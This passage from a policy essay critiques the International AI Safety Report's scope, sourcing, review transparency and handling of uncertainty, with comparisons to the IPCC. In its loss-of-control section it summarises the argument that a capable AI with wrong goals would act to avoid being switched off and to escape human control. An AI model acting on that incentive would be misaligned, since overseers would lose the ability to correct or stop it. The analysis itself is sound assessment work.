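The first of these reasons is weak because, as the writers point out, the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. A focus on risks with thin evidence is a fairly good reason to leave out bias, which the interim report called a well-evidenced problem, but a poor reason to leave out privacy. According to the 2025 report, nobody knew how much personal data general-purpose models had been trained on or how likely they were to expose it, and AI agents that act on a user's behalf had created new privacy risks. These look like emerging risks under the 2026 definition. Harms from AI-generated media stayed in, although the 2026 report counts them among the risks with robust evidence. So the writers must also have used another test, which they do not state.

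Avoiding duplication with the UN makes sense for officials who will read both reports. But the General Assembly created the UN panel only in August 2025, a month after planning for the 2026 report had ended. The organisers could anticipate the panel, since the UN was already moving towards its own report a year earlier. Even so, the panel had barely started by February 2026, so a reader who wanted an assessment of AI and privacy then could not get one from it.

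In his foreword, Bengio writes that the narrowing followed "extensive consultation". He does not say whom he consulted, when, or whether anyone objected. At least one government cared about a topic that was dropped. In another foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. These concerns would have fitted naturally in the dropped section on the global divide.

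The change also fits poorly with the rules' principle of comprehensiveness, which the UK government's press release listed first among the qualities that would underpin the drafting. Under that principle, the Chair chooses which systems to cover, but the report should then cover all their risks. The 2026 report covers the same systems as before and fewer of their risks. Another paragraph of the rules gives the Chair authority over scope without that restriction, which could be read as permitting the change. But the rules also call for a review and update before any further reports, and amending one sentence then would have been enough to allow a narrower report. By October 2025, the only change recorded on the UK government's page for the rules was a new list of panel members.

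### Does a report on risks lean towards alarm?

The Report focuses on risks but does not seem to exaggerate them. According to the 2026 report's executive summary, AI has had no effect on overall employment so far, its use for manipulation is not yet widespread, and current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. Writers trying to frighten readers would probably have left these findings out of the summary. Still, someone who reads eight sections on possible harms and none on benefits may end up more worried than the evidence justifies, and Seoighe did object to the interim report's tone as too negative.

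Stating the limit helps only the readers who notice it, though. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview that the AI news site published for the launch, describes the 2026 report as covering "the full range of risks that general-purpose AI presents". If a journalist who specialises in AI can miss the limit, a busy official could too. It is easy to miss because the report lists the dropped topics in a footnote and does not mention them in the part of the introduction headed "Changes since the 2025 Report". The executive summary also sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories without adding that the report covers only some of the risks in each.

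An official who believes that the Report covers everything may conclude that privacy and bias are no longer serious problems. So a report confined to risks could make readers too worried about AI in general and not worried enough about the particular harms it leaves out.

Leaving out benefits matters most when a government has to make a decision. Suppose a health ministry is considering delaying the use of a new model in hospitals. The Report can help it understand how the model might fail, but not how many patients would lose out during the delay. The ministry needs to know both to respond proportionately. It would have to find evidence of the benefits elsewhere, and companies selling the model would be keen to supply it.

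There seems to be little published criticism of the Report's scope. A Carnegie Endowment paper from August 2024 says the project had accomplished a great deal in a short time, but calls its scope narrow. The Report then still covered all six topics that later lost their sections. Bengio had given a partial answer in May, when he wrote that the next edition would have to balance breadth against depth. The table gives little support for defending the 2026 report on those grounds. The seven topics in both editions took up 49 pages in 2025 and 44 in 2026, so dropping the others does not seem to have made room for longer discussion.

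Researchers who care most about present harms have more to object to now than they did in 2024. Seoighe, who was involved in the project, made a similar point. He wanted the Report to discuss fundamental rights assessments, which examine how a system might affect people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it, and he called their absence a significant omission. The 2026 report still covers some harms that are happening today, such as scams and sexual images made without consent. But most of the topics it dropped concern harms that AI developers cause in the ordinary course of business, by using people's data and creative work, consuming energy or dominating a market. There is no sign that the companies that reviewed the Report asked for this change, but without any record of the consultation, outsiders cannot check.

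People who think AI risk is overstated would probably object to the focus on the frontier. If AI changes society as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, many of its harms will come from how organisations use fairly ordinary systems, and a report that selects risks by their connection to the newest capabilities may miss those harms. The best reply is that the 2026 report does not assume rapid progress, since it presents four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. This answers the objection about forecasts but does not justify the choice of which harms to study.

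### Policy neutrality and the precautionary principle

The ban on policy recommendations is easier to test, because one can look for recommendations in the text. The interim report's conclusion contains one. Bengio writes that AI's impact is likely to be profound and progress might continue to be rapid, so "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus". He also calls for resources to understand and deal with the risks.

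The precautionary principle, often applied to environmental policy, says roughly that governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a possible serious harm. Critics reply that caution can do harm too. Evidence about AI cannot settle this dispute, which is about how to act when the evidence is incomplete. The introduction to the same report says that policymakers must judge how much prudence and caution is appropriate, but the conclusion makes that judgement for them.

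In Bengio's defence, the countries at Bletchley Park had asked that the Report identify research priorities, so a call for resources to understand the risks falls within his mandate. But a call to address the risks, or to broker consensus about them, goes beyond it.

The conclusion of the 2025 report no longer mentions the precautionary principle, but Bengio still writes of "an urgent need to work towards international agreement" and repeats the call for resources. This is worse in one respect, because readers of the interim report who rejected the principle could see why they might also reject the conclusion. In the 2025 report, the urgency appears to follow directly from the facts about AI's likely impact, although it still depends on a view about how cautious to be. International agreement is also a policy that a government could reasonably oppose.

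The promise not to recommend policies has also become looser. The 2024 rules excluded policy recommendations, but the 2025 report says that it does not recommend "specific policies", and the 2026 report that it does not make "specific policy recommendations". A general call for international agreement fits the newer wording but breaks the original rule. The 2026 report's executive summary and introduction are closer to what the rules require, because they contain no such call and describe the dangers of acting too early as well as too late.

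Bengio is less restrained in interviews. At the 2026 launch he told Transformer that capabilities were advancing much faster than ways of managing the risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". This could mean only that the decision is theirs, but most people would hear a call to act. He also argued, speaking as a researcher rather than as Chair, that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement. He is entitled to his own views, and it helps that he distinguishes the two roles, but officials who read both the interview and the Report may not.

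### How the IPCC sets its scope

At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, some of whom meet to draft an outline. The member governments then approve the outline in plenary before the authors start writing. Outsiders can read the approved outline and later compare it with the finished assessment, so the authors cannot easily drop a chapter unnoticed. Governments that have agreed to the questions also find it harder to dismiss the answers as irrelevant. But approval takes time and gives governments a chance to keep awkward questions out. The process is also less open than it sounds, as the 2010 review found.

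The IPCC must also be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it still assesses policies. Its volume on limiting climate change examines what measures such as carbon taxes achieve and cost. It can also say how far emissions would have to fall to keep warming below a given level, and leave the choice of level to governments. The interim report's conclusion could similarly have set out what a government that accepts the precautionary principle has reason to do now, and what a government that wants stronger evidence should look out for.

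The Report only partly meets the marker for openly set scope. Each edition states its limits, and the rules make clear who decides on them, but readers find out about a change only when the new edition appears, and they cannot see how Bengio, as Chair, decided on it. Having governments approve the scope, as the IPCC does, would be a mistake, because it would be slow and would give governments a power that the organisers deliberately withheld from them. Bengio could publish a draft outline, invite comments for a month, and give a reason for each topic he drops. Until he does, readers should not take a topic's absence from the Report as evidence that it matters less.

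## Gathering evidence and reviewing drafts

Once Bengio has settled the topics, the writers look for relevant research, decide what to cite, and send their drafts out for review. Every edition has a reference list, so outsiders can follow the choice of evidence fairly well, but they can see much less of the review.

### Which sources the writers may use

Because the field moves fast, the UK government's rules let the writers cite work that has not been through peer review, in which independent experts vet a paper before publication. A journal can take a year to publish a paper, and by then the developer may have replaced the model the paper tested. AI researchers therefore post many papers online as preprints, and companies publish their own test results in documents called system cards. If the writers had to wait for peer review, they could say very little about the newest models.

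The rules still ask for high quality without defining it, and a reference list doesn't show why the writers thought a particular source was good enough. Whether a source is good enough also depends on what they use it for. A company's announcement is good evidence that it has launched a product, but not that the product works. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cite announcements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that both companies have built AI agents meant to find and fix security flaws, not to prove that the agents succeed.

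Most factual claims in the body of the 2026 report carry a number that leads to a full reference, usually with a web address. This works well for short papers but less well for long documents, because the references to reports and system cards give no page numbers. For example, the report cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to support claims about manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a reader checking one of them has to search the whole document. Sometimes the cited document doesn't contain the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that developers report their biological and chemical tests in varying detail and withhold some results entirely because publishing them could be dangerous.

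### The asterisk

All three editions mark some references with an asterisk to show a link to the AI industry. The 2026 report marks papers published by a for-profit AI company and papers with more than half of their authors at such a company. The asterisk appears in both the text and the reference list, so readers see it next to the claim. The IPCC's marking rule instead concerned whether a source had gone through peer review.

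The passage on biological weapons shows how the asterisk helps. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which AI systems without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks resembling the acquisition of a biological weapon. The sentence does not name the company, but the asterisk prompts readers to check the reference, which is Anthropic's system card. Two earlier studies, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, found small effects or none, and only OpenAI's is marked with an asterisk.

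The asterisk only marks that a company's interests might affect the result, so readers still have to work out in which direction. Anthropic may prefer not to find that its model is dangerous, but such a finding would also advertise how capable the model is.

The writers do not seem to apply their own definition consistently, however. The 2026 reference list includes the two *Nature* papers on AlphaFold, most of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs. It also includes the 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current AI models. None of the three has an asterisk, although the definition makes no exception for peer-reviewed work. The writers may have left these papers unmarked because independent reviewers had already checked them. But peer review does not remove a company's interest in the result, and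 a reader who relies on the definition will take these papers for independent research.

### The references in one chapter

The cyberattacks section of the 2026 report gives an idea of how much the writers rely on each kind of source. The table below counts every distinct reference number in that section, including those in its boxes, table and figure captions. It groups all asterisked references together and sorts the rest by where they appeared, according to the reference list.

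| Type of source | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked with an asterisk | 32 | 35% |
| Other preprints | 24 | 26% |
| Peer-reviewed journals and conferences | 15 | 16% |
| Governments and other public bodies | 12 | 13% |
| Think tanks and other organisations | 9 | 10% |
| Total | 92 | 100% |

Six of the asterisked references are also preprints, which brings the total to 30. So about a third of the references come from industry, about a third are preprints, and only about a sixth appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. In the IPCC's third assessment, the peer-reviewed share for the physical climate was 84 per cent.

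The comparison is a little unfair to the Report, because some preprints go through peer review later. For example, the 2026 reference list includes a study of whether AI developers will run out of training data both as a 2022 preprint and as a 2024 conference paper. The count also treats every reference as a separate work. Two of the preprints in the cyberattacks section share an identification number, so they are probably one paper that changed its title. The writers cite it under one title for test results and under the other for the point that tests can understate the real risk, so readers could easily think that two separate studies support the section.

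The section's average also understates how much some of its conclusions depend on companies. One table assesses whether AI contributed to recent trends in cybercrime and influence operations. It draws on 14 sources, 11 of which have an asterisk. The other three come from the World Economic Forum, the US intelligence community and the EU's diplomatic service. The writers had few alternatives, because AI companies can see how people misuse their models and security companies can see attacks on their customers, while university researchers usually see neither.

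Six of those 11 sources come from cybersecurity firms, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which most people would not call AI companies. Marking them goes beyond the strict definition but is useful because a firm that sells protection against attacks may gain when readers worry about them. Bengio and colleagues also warn that reports of this kind rarely show whether AI caused a trend. An official reading the section can be fairly confident that attackers use AI, but much less confident about how much damage this has added.

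The report does not mark references to its writers' own work. At least eight of the 92 references have an author who wrote for the 2026 report or served as a senior adviser to it. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the writers, is an author of four of them, two of which are the same paper listed under different titles. Three more come from the AI Security Institute, which supplies most of the Secretariat. Some of this is unavoidable when experts assess their own field, and IPCC authors cite themselves too. But people tend to overrate their own research, and a second symbol would let readers allow for that.

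### A claim that the references do not support

According to the box of key information that opens the cyberattacks section, an AI agent in a "premier cyber competition" found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, which placed it in the top 5 per cent of over 400 mostly human teams. Readers cannot trace this claim because the box gives no references.

Two pages later, Bengio and colleagues give the 77 per cent figure again, this time with references, and attribute it to the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Competitors in that final used AI systems to search for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, which is hard to reconcile with a field of mostly human teams. Nothing else in the section mentions 400 teams or a place in the top 5 per cent. The writers may have merged the results of two competitions.

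If so, the error is small, because the section contains plenty of other evidence that AI systems can find vulnerabilities. But many officials will read only the box. Outsiders could trace the glacier error through the IPCC's review record, but nobody outside the Report's team can find out how this claim passed review.

### Who reviews the drafts

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe the review of the text in a few sentences:

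1. Outside experts on each subject review early drafts.
2. The writers combine the chapters into a single draft.
3. The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups review the combined draft.
4. The writers, the lead writers and the Chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate".

This order makes sense because specialists can correct a technical mistake before other chapters come to depend on it, and later reviewers can check whether the chapters agree. The description leaves out how long reviewers had, how many comments they made and how many of those led to changes.

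It also does not mention the panel meetings or the Secretariat's collation of the panel's comments. The UK government's rules required both for the interim and 2025 reports, with at least two meetings per report, but it is unclear whether these practices continued for the 2026 report.

Review has become much broader since the interim report, which Bengio did not allow companies to review. Bengio and colleagues list 48 companies and civil society groups as reviewers of the 2026 report, up from 33 for the 2025 report, in addition to the 71 informal reviewers.

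The informal reviewers probably include the subject experts who read the early drafts, although the acknowledgements do not list who read which chapter. The informal reviewers were well qualified. Three of them, Jasper Götting, Seth Donoughe and Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote a study that the 2026 report cites for its finding that an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at solving problems in virology laboratories. If they read that passage, they could tell whether it described the study correctly. They would be less likely to suggest that the study was weak, so the writers would also need a reviewer with no stake in it.

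Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the 2026 report, Google through its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Together they published 18 of the 92 references in its cyberattacks section. They know their own evidence best and could correct misunderstandings of it, but they could also ask for a softer description of their models or a more flattering one of their safeguards. There is no sign that they did, although only their review comments would show for certain.

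### How review works at the IPCC

Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to review an IPCC draft, whereas the Report's organisers appear to choose their reviewers. Experts who take part in both rounds of IPCC review can check whether the authors dealt with their objections and repeat them if not. The companies and civil society groups that review the Report seem to see only one combined draft, so they could learn what happened to their comments only by comparing that draft with the published edition, when it is too late to object.

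The IPCC counted 78,007 comments on the drafts of its 2021 volume on the physical climate, or about 333 for each of the volume's 234 authors. Reviewers made 23,462 comments on the first draft and 51,387 on the second, and governments made 3,158 on the final draft. The Report's organisers have given no comment count for any edition, so outsiders cannot tell whether its reviewers sent a few hundred comments or many thousands.

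The IPCC's Review Editors do not write the chapters they check, and at the end they report in writing on whether the authors have considered every substantive comment. The Report has no equivalent role. Its senior advisers could not do the job independently, because the rules have them guide and support the writers, so they would be checking work they had helped to shape. Neither could the Chair, who is responsible for the text.

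After the IPCC accepts an assessment, it publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website. Few people will read all 78,007 comments, but a critic who doubts one paragraph can look up what reviewers said about it, which gives authors a reason to reply properly. Publication doesn't guarantee a correct text, as the glacier error showed.

### What readers cannot check

The Report appears not to have published any review comments or replies. The contents lists of the interim, 2025 and 2026 reports have no section for them, and the rules do not require one. The interim report has a short section for the differing views of panel members, but it covers only disagreements that remained at the end.

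Without the reviewers' comments, a reader who finds a mistake cannot tell whether the reviewers missed it or the writers ignored their comments. If the reviewers missed the problem with the 77 per cent figure, the next edition needs reviewers who compare the summaries with the chapters. Otherwise, it needs someone to make sure that the writers act on comments.

Readers also cannot see whose comments had the most effect. Suppose a company and a civil society group disagreed about how well a safeguard works, and the published text adopts the company's view. The writers may have had better evidence for that view, or they may have found the company's engineers more persuasive because the engineers knew more about the product. The same doubt applies to comments from governments. The UK government's assurance that neither industry nor governments influenced the content would be much easier to assess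 if people could read what both had asked for.

The long list of reviewers is less informative than it seems, because an organisation gets the same line in the acknowledgements whether it sent in thirty pages of criticism or corrected two dates. The phrase "where appropriate" is a reasonable instruction to the writers, who should reject bad suggestions, but it gives outsiders no way to distinguish a good rejection from a careless one.

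### What publication would cost

Copying the IPCC's whole procedure would take too long. The IPCC gives reviewers about eight weeks for each of the two main drafts, so the two reviews would take about 16 weeks, not counting revisions. The planning phase of the 2026 Report ended in July 2025 and the Report came out the following February, which left about seven months for writing, review and production. With two eight-week reviews, the writers would have had to stop adding evidence much earlier, and the Report would have been more out of date on publication.

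Publishing the comments from the existing review, with replies, would take far less work. The 2026 Report had about 175 reviewers, counting each organisation and each seat on the panel as one. No figures exist for how much they wrote, but suppose each made 30 comments and a short reply took five minutes. The 33 writers would then need about 440 hours to write some 5,250 replies, or 13 hours each. If an average reply took 20 minutes, each writer would need about 53 hours, which is more than a working week. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. But the writers already have to read the comments and decide what to do about them, so the extra work is mainly writing down their decisions. They could also publish the replies a few months after the Report, as the IPCC does, to avoid delaying it.

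A more serious drawback of publishing comments may be the effect on what reviewers are willing to write. A company might explain an unpublished test to the writers in confidence but not in public. An official might hesitate to criticise a passage if journalists could later quote the comment. Some comments on biological weapons or cyberattacks could contain information that should not be public. Organisations that know their comments will be published may write them to impress their supporters rather than to help the writers.

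Most of these problems have partial solutions. The organisers could announce in advance that they will publish comments, let reviewers mark passages as confidential, and remove anything dangerous. They could also identify each reviewer only as a company, a government nominee, a civil society group or an academic. This would hide who made each comment but still show whether the report's writers treated one group differently from another. Reviewers in a small group might find it hard to stay anonymous, since readers could guess which company was defending a particular model.

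If the organisers still thought full publication was too much, they could publish two or three pages per chapter with the main objections and the writers' answers. This would be easier to read than thousands of comments, but the writers would choose which objections counted as the main ones, so the organisers would need to appoint someone from outside the writing group to check the selection. The 2026 report has only three chapters, and one such person for each could do much of what the IPCC's Review Editors do.

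### Traceable evidence and documented review

The Report largely meets the marker for traceable evidence. Readers can follow most claims in the body of the text to a source, and the asterisk marks many of the sources with a commercial interest. The main faults are that the summary boxes lack references, citations of long documents lack page numbers, and the use of the asterisk does not match its definition. The writers could fix all three in the next edition without changing how they choose evidence. The heavy use of company sources is harder to change, because on some questions only the companies have the data. An official should give less weight to a conclusion that rests mainly on asterisked references, particularly if the company concerned would benefit from it.

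The Report does not meet the marker for documented review. Many well-qualified people read the drafts, and this probably improved the text a good deal. But outsiders cannot check whether it did, because the organisers publish the reviewers' names but not their comments. This is the clearest case so far of the Report falling short of the IPCC in a way that its newness and tight schedule do not explain. Starting with the next edition, the organisers could tell reviewers before they begin that their comments will be made public.

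## Recording disagreement and uncertainty

The organisers do not publish review comments, so readers have to learn from the finished text how much experts disagree. The UK government's rules require the text to show where researchers at large disagree about AI, and why. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel who disagree with the draft itself can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

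One way to test the first requirement is to follow two important questions through the 2025 and 2026 reports: how fast AI will improve, and how likely people are to lose control of it.

### How fast AI will improve

In the 2025 report, Bengio writes that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" in the coming months and years, and that expert opinion and evidence support each possibility. He does not define the three speeds, although the section opens with definitions of eleven other terms. Almost no later outcome could prove this statement wrong.

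Bengio is much better at explaining why experts disagree. The main dispute is about scaling, or training models with more computing power and data. Some researchers expect scaling and refinements of existing methods to produce AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They point out that performance has improved predictably with scale, and that larger models overcame many faults of the early ones. Critics reply that current systems partly rely on memorising their training data and lack common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world, so further progress may need new ideas. Bengio notes against the first group that the scaling trends have no mathematical guarantee, and against the critics that some models have solved problems whose solutions were not in their training data.

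He does not say how many experts hold each view. He cites one work for the first position and four for the second, but readers cannot infer the level of support among experts from those numbers.

The 2026 report replaces the three speeds with four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed with the Report's team. The table summarises the scenarios as Bengio and colleagues present them.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What would lead to it | Historical comparison |
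|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs much help | Larger training runs bring little, investment falls, or no major breakthrough comes | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at 500 knots |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its errors | Existing methods still bring gains, but data, hardware and energy run short | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
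| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long digital tasks | Computing power and data keep growing, and developers overcome current limits | Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Algorithmic breakthroughs, and AI that contributes more and more to AI development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

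This is a clear improvement, because in 2030 someone will be able to check roughly which scenario came true. But Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible without giving probabilities, and "plausible" could mean 5 per cent or 50. The IPCC does not give probabilities for its emissions scenarios either, but it has a better reason, since future emissions depend largely on what governments choose to do. The OECD's scenarios depend more on technical facts, for which experts could at least estimate probabilities.

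The 2026 report does give odds on some narrower questions. Several come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters. Its experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 55 per cent by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. In their median scenario, AI would use 7.4 per cent of US electricity by the end of 2030.

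In a pilot study, participants estimated how likely AI was to advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among "superforecasters", who are skilled generalists. The estimate rose to 18 per cent, apparently among the superforecasters, when participants assumed that AI had begun to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

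This is the most informative account of disagreement in either edition. It identifies two groups, shows how far apart they are, and suggests what evidence would lead them to agree. But it leaves out how many people took part and how widely their answers varied, so a median of 20 per cent could mean that nearly everyone said about 20, or that the answers ran from 1 to 90.

Forecasts with numbers and dates also let readers find out when experts were wrong, which the wording "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" does not. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that a model has scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. The experts' forecast for mathematics was therefore probably much too low.

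The writers handle some other projections less carefully. The key information box in the same section gives forecasts that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. The text below it gives an increase of roughly 3,000-fold if growth continued at its recent rate of fivefold a year. At that rate, computing power would grow 125-fold in three years and 3,000-fold in about five. The two figures may have different starting points, but the writers do not explain the difference.

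Another slip concerns algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing power a model needs to reach a given performance. Bengio and colleagues sensibly give a range for its growth, from two-fold to six-fold a year, but write that growth at the upper end would let models reach the same performance with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. Growing six-fold a year for four years would reduce the computing power needed about 1,300-fold.

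Elsewhere, the International AI Safety Report gives a single figure where a range would have helped. It says that the length of the software tasks AI can complete 80 per cent of the time has doubled about every seven months, from a few seconds in 2019 to about 30 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AI Security Institute, May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months. Starting from 30 minutes, the task length after two years would be about five and a half hours at the slower rate and about 26 hours at the faster one. The report's writers could not have known the later estimate, but they could have shown how much their projection depended on the rate.

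### How likely loss of control is

The 2025 report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio reports a broad consensus that AI at the time could not cause this. He also reports three views about the next several years, citing nobody for any of them. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think its likelihood is modest but its severity great enough to warrant attention.

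Bengio and colleagues (2026) improve on this by citing six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. Readers can therefore look up some of the people on each side.

The newer account is less informative in other respects. It no longer mentions experts who think loss of control is likely, only those who consider it implausible or "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". The second description could apply to someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent or at 80. The account also omits the phrase about the next several years, so readers do not know what period the experts had in mind.

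The definition has also changed, and now includes cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. In the box of key information, some experts consider loss of control itself implausible, while in the body they consider catastrophic outcomes implausible. These are different views, since someone could expect AI systems to escape control but do limited damage. Bengio made this point in 2025 by comparing such systems to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

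Both editions explain fairly well why experts disagree. According to the 2026 report, experts have different expectations about what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy it. The 2025 report gives more detail on one argument, which draws on mathematical models. Some of these models suggest that a capable system can achieve most goals more reliably if no overseer can interfere. Even a system whose only goal was to fetch coffee would then have an incentive to make itself hard to switch off. So if training gave a capable system the wrong goals, it would probably act to undermine human control.

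Bengio then sets out the weaknesses of this argument. Some of the models wrongly assume that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely. They also rely on the idea of an AI system's goals, which researchers do not understand well and cannot directly observe in today's systems. Assessments should present debates this way, so that a reader who doubts the conclusion can see which premise to question. But the 2026 section on loss of control leaves the argument out.

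Both editions also list missing evidence. In 2025 the open questions included which capabilities an AI system would need to escape control, and whether making AI behave as intended gets easier or harder as its abilities grow. Bengio added that evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable, because companies have economic reasons to bias their own. The 2026 report adds the questions of what level of risk should make safeguards mandatory and how different capabilities might interact. Bengio and colleagues also list "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps.

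The Report therefore does most of what the rules require, since it shows where experts disagree and usually why. It seldom records who holds each view or how many do, but the rules do not require this.

### Dissent within the panel

In the interim report, Bengio gives a page to the panel's "Differing views". It has two entries, both by Seoighe, the Irish member.

In the first entry, he objected to the report's tone. He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could undermine its effect on policymakers. In the second, along with his requests about regulation and human rights, he asked future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on.

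Neither entry disputes a particular finding, and each is a short summary without a reply from Bengio. Still, the procedure worked, because readers could learn that one government's nominee thought the report too gloomy and could check later whether anything had changed. The 2025 report's key findings include a warning that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", which may be an answer to him. Readers can tell little from the page about how common his view was, since any of the other 31 members may have agreed with him without asking for an entry.

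The contents lists of the 2025 and 2026 reports show no page for dissents. No footnote records a dissent in the 2025 report's executive summary or section on loss of control, or in the 2026 report's sections on future capabilities and loss of control. A footnote elsewhere could still record one, although that would be odd given that Seoighe's dissent had its own page.

If there were no dissents, the members may have agreed with the text, or Bengio may have revised it until nobody objected. Some may have disagreed but preferred not to say so publicly, as an official who needed a ministry's permission might. Members may also not have had the option in 2026, because the UK government's rules on disputes applied only to the interim and 2025 reports. The organisers could settle that last point by stating that panel members could record a dissent and that none did.

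A more serious limitation is that the rules give this right only to the panel. The writers and senior advisers have no equivalent, though they include prominent people on both sides, such as Narayanan and Hinton. The 2025 Report says that its contributors continue to disagree "on several questions, minor and major", but not who disagrees about what. A disclaimer adds that the text does not represent the views of the Chair or of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. Readers cannot tell from the Report whether Narayanan, for example, accepts the passage on loss of control.

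### The IPCC's calibrated language

Since its fifth assessment, the IPCC has asked its authors to express uncertainty on two scales. The first is confidence, which runs from very low to very high and combines two ratings. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when evidence is limited and agreement is low. Authors use their judgement for the combinations in between.

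The second scale is likelihood. Authors use it when they can put a probability on a defined outcome, based on observations, models or expert judgement. The main terms are these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

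The scales measure different things. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in any probability given for an event nobody has studied.

The Report uses many of the same words but has no scale for them. In the 2025 report, for example, Bengio writes that unless progress is extremely rapid, AI is "unlikely" to develop the capabilities needed for loss of control in the next several years. A climate official would read this as a probability of at most 33 per cent. Bengio may have meant 30 per cent or 3 per cent, and the difference would matter to anyone deciding how much to spend on preparation.

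### Translating a statement about loss of control

To express the 2025 statement about loss of control in the IPCC's language, the report would need a sentence like "It is unlikely that an AI system will escape human control by 2035", with a level of confidence attached. The table shows which inputs for such a sentence the two editions supply.

| Input | What the Report supplies | What is missing |
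|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Systems operate outside anyone's control | How many systems, for how long, and what counts as extremely costly |
| Date | The next several years (2025), or none (2026) | A year |
| Conditions | Four scenarios for AI progress (2026) | Which scenario to assume, and which safeguards |
| Evidence | Mostly laboratory studies, with unclear implications for future systems | A formal rating |
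| Agreement | Expert opinion "varies greatly" | The number of experts who hold each view |
| Probability | "Implausible", "modest-likelihood" or "likely" (2025) | Any figures |

The confidence scale is easy enough to apply to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that there is not enough evidence to determine reliably whether today's AI capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control, so the evidence is limited. Agreement is clearly low. Confidence in any statement about the probability of loss of control would therefore be low or very low.

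The 2025 report's description of expert disagreement cannot be translated into the IPCC's likelihood scale. Suppose its three groups of experts meant probabilities of 1, 10 and 70 per cent, which are invented figures that fit the report's words. If a third of experts belonged to each group, the average would be 27 per cent, which the IPCC would call unlikely. If the groups made up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of experts, the average would be about 6 per cent, or very unlikely. If they made up 20, 30 and 50 per cent, it would be about 38 per cent, or about as likely as not. The report's description fits all three cases equally well. Even with the right proportions, the average would mean little if the experts had different outcomes or dates in mind, or if some were much better judges than others.

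The writers could instead multiply the probabilities of the three factors in the 2026 report: that AI develops the necessary capabilities, that it then has a tendency to use them harmfully, and that people deploy it where it can do so. The report gives no estimate for any of these. If each were known only to lie between 10 and 90 per cent, the product could be anything from 0.1 to 73 per cent.

So the IPCC's language permits at most a statement like "AI systems may escape human control in the coming years (limited evidence, low agreement)", with no likelihood term. This is less precise than many readers would like, but it improves on the original because it separates the weakness of the evidence from the disagreement among experts.

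Other statements would be much easier to translate. Bengio and colleagues write that limits on chip production are unlikely to prevent developers from scaling up the largest models at current rates until 2030, if investment is sustained. They could have added a probability range with little extra work, because the sentence has a fairly clear outcome, a date and a condition, and draws on quantitative estimates of chip production.

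### Should the Report give probabilities?

There is a good case for describing the disagreement about loss of control without giving a probability. Nobody has yet seen the kind of irreversible loss of control that the Report describes, so there is no past frequency to base an estimate on, and researchers do not agree on a model to use instead. A probability would have to come from the same experts who disagree. Journalists would probably repeat the number without the caveats. The risk also depends on what governments and companies do about it, perhaps after reading the Report.

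The IPCC would probably not give a likelihood for loss of control either. The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review advised the IPCC to use probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence behind them. The Report therefore does not fall below the IPCC's standard by leaving the likelihood out.

None of this is a reason to leave out how many experts hold each view. Suppose a minister is deciding how much to spend on research into keeping AI under control. A small programme might be enough for now if one expert in twenty thinks loss of control likely, but waiting would be hard to defend if half do. The phrase "some experts" covers both cases. It also makes small groups look bigger, because a view held by a handful of people gets as much space as one held by hundreds. This can exaggerate doubts about the risks of AI as easily as alarm.

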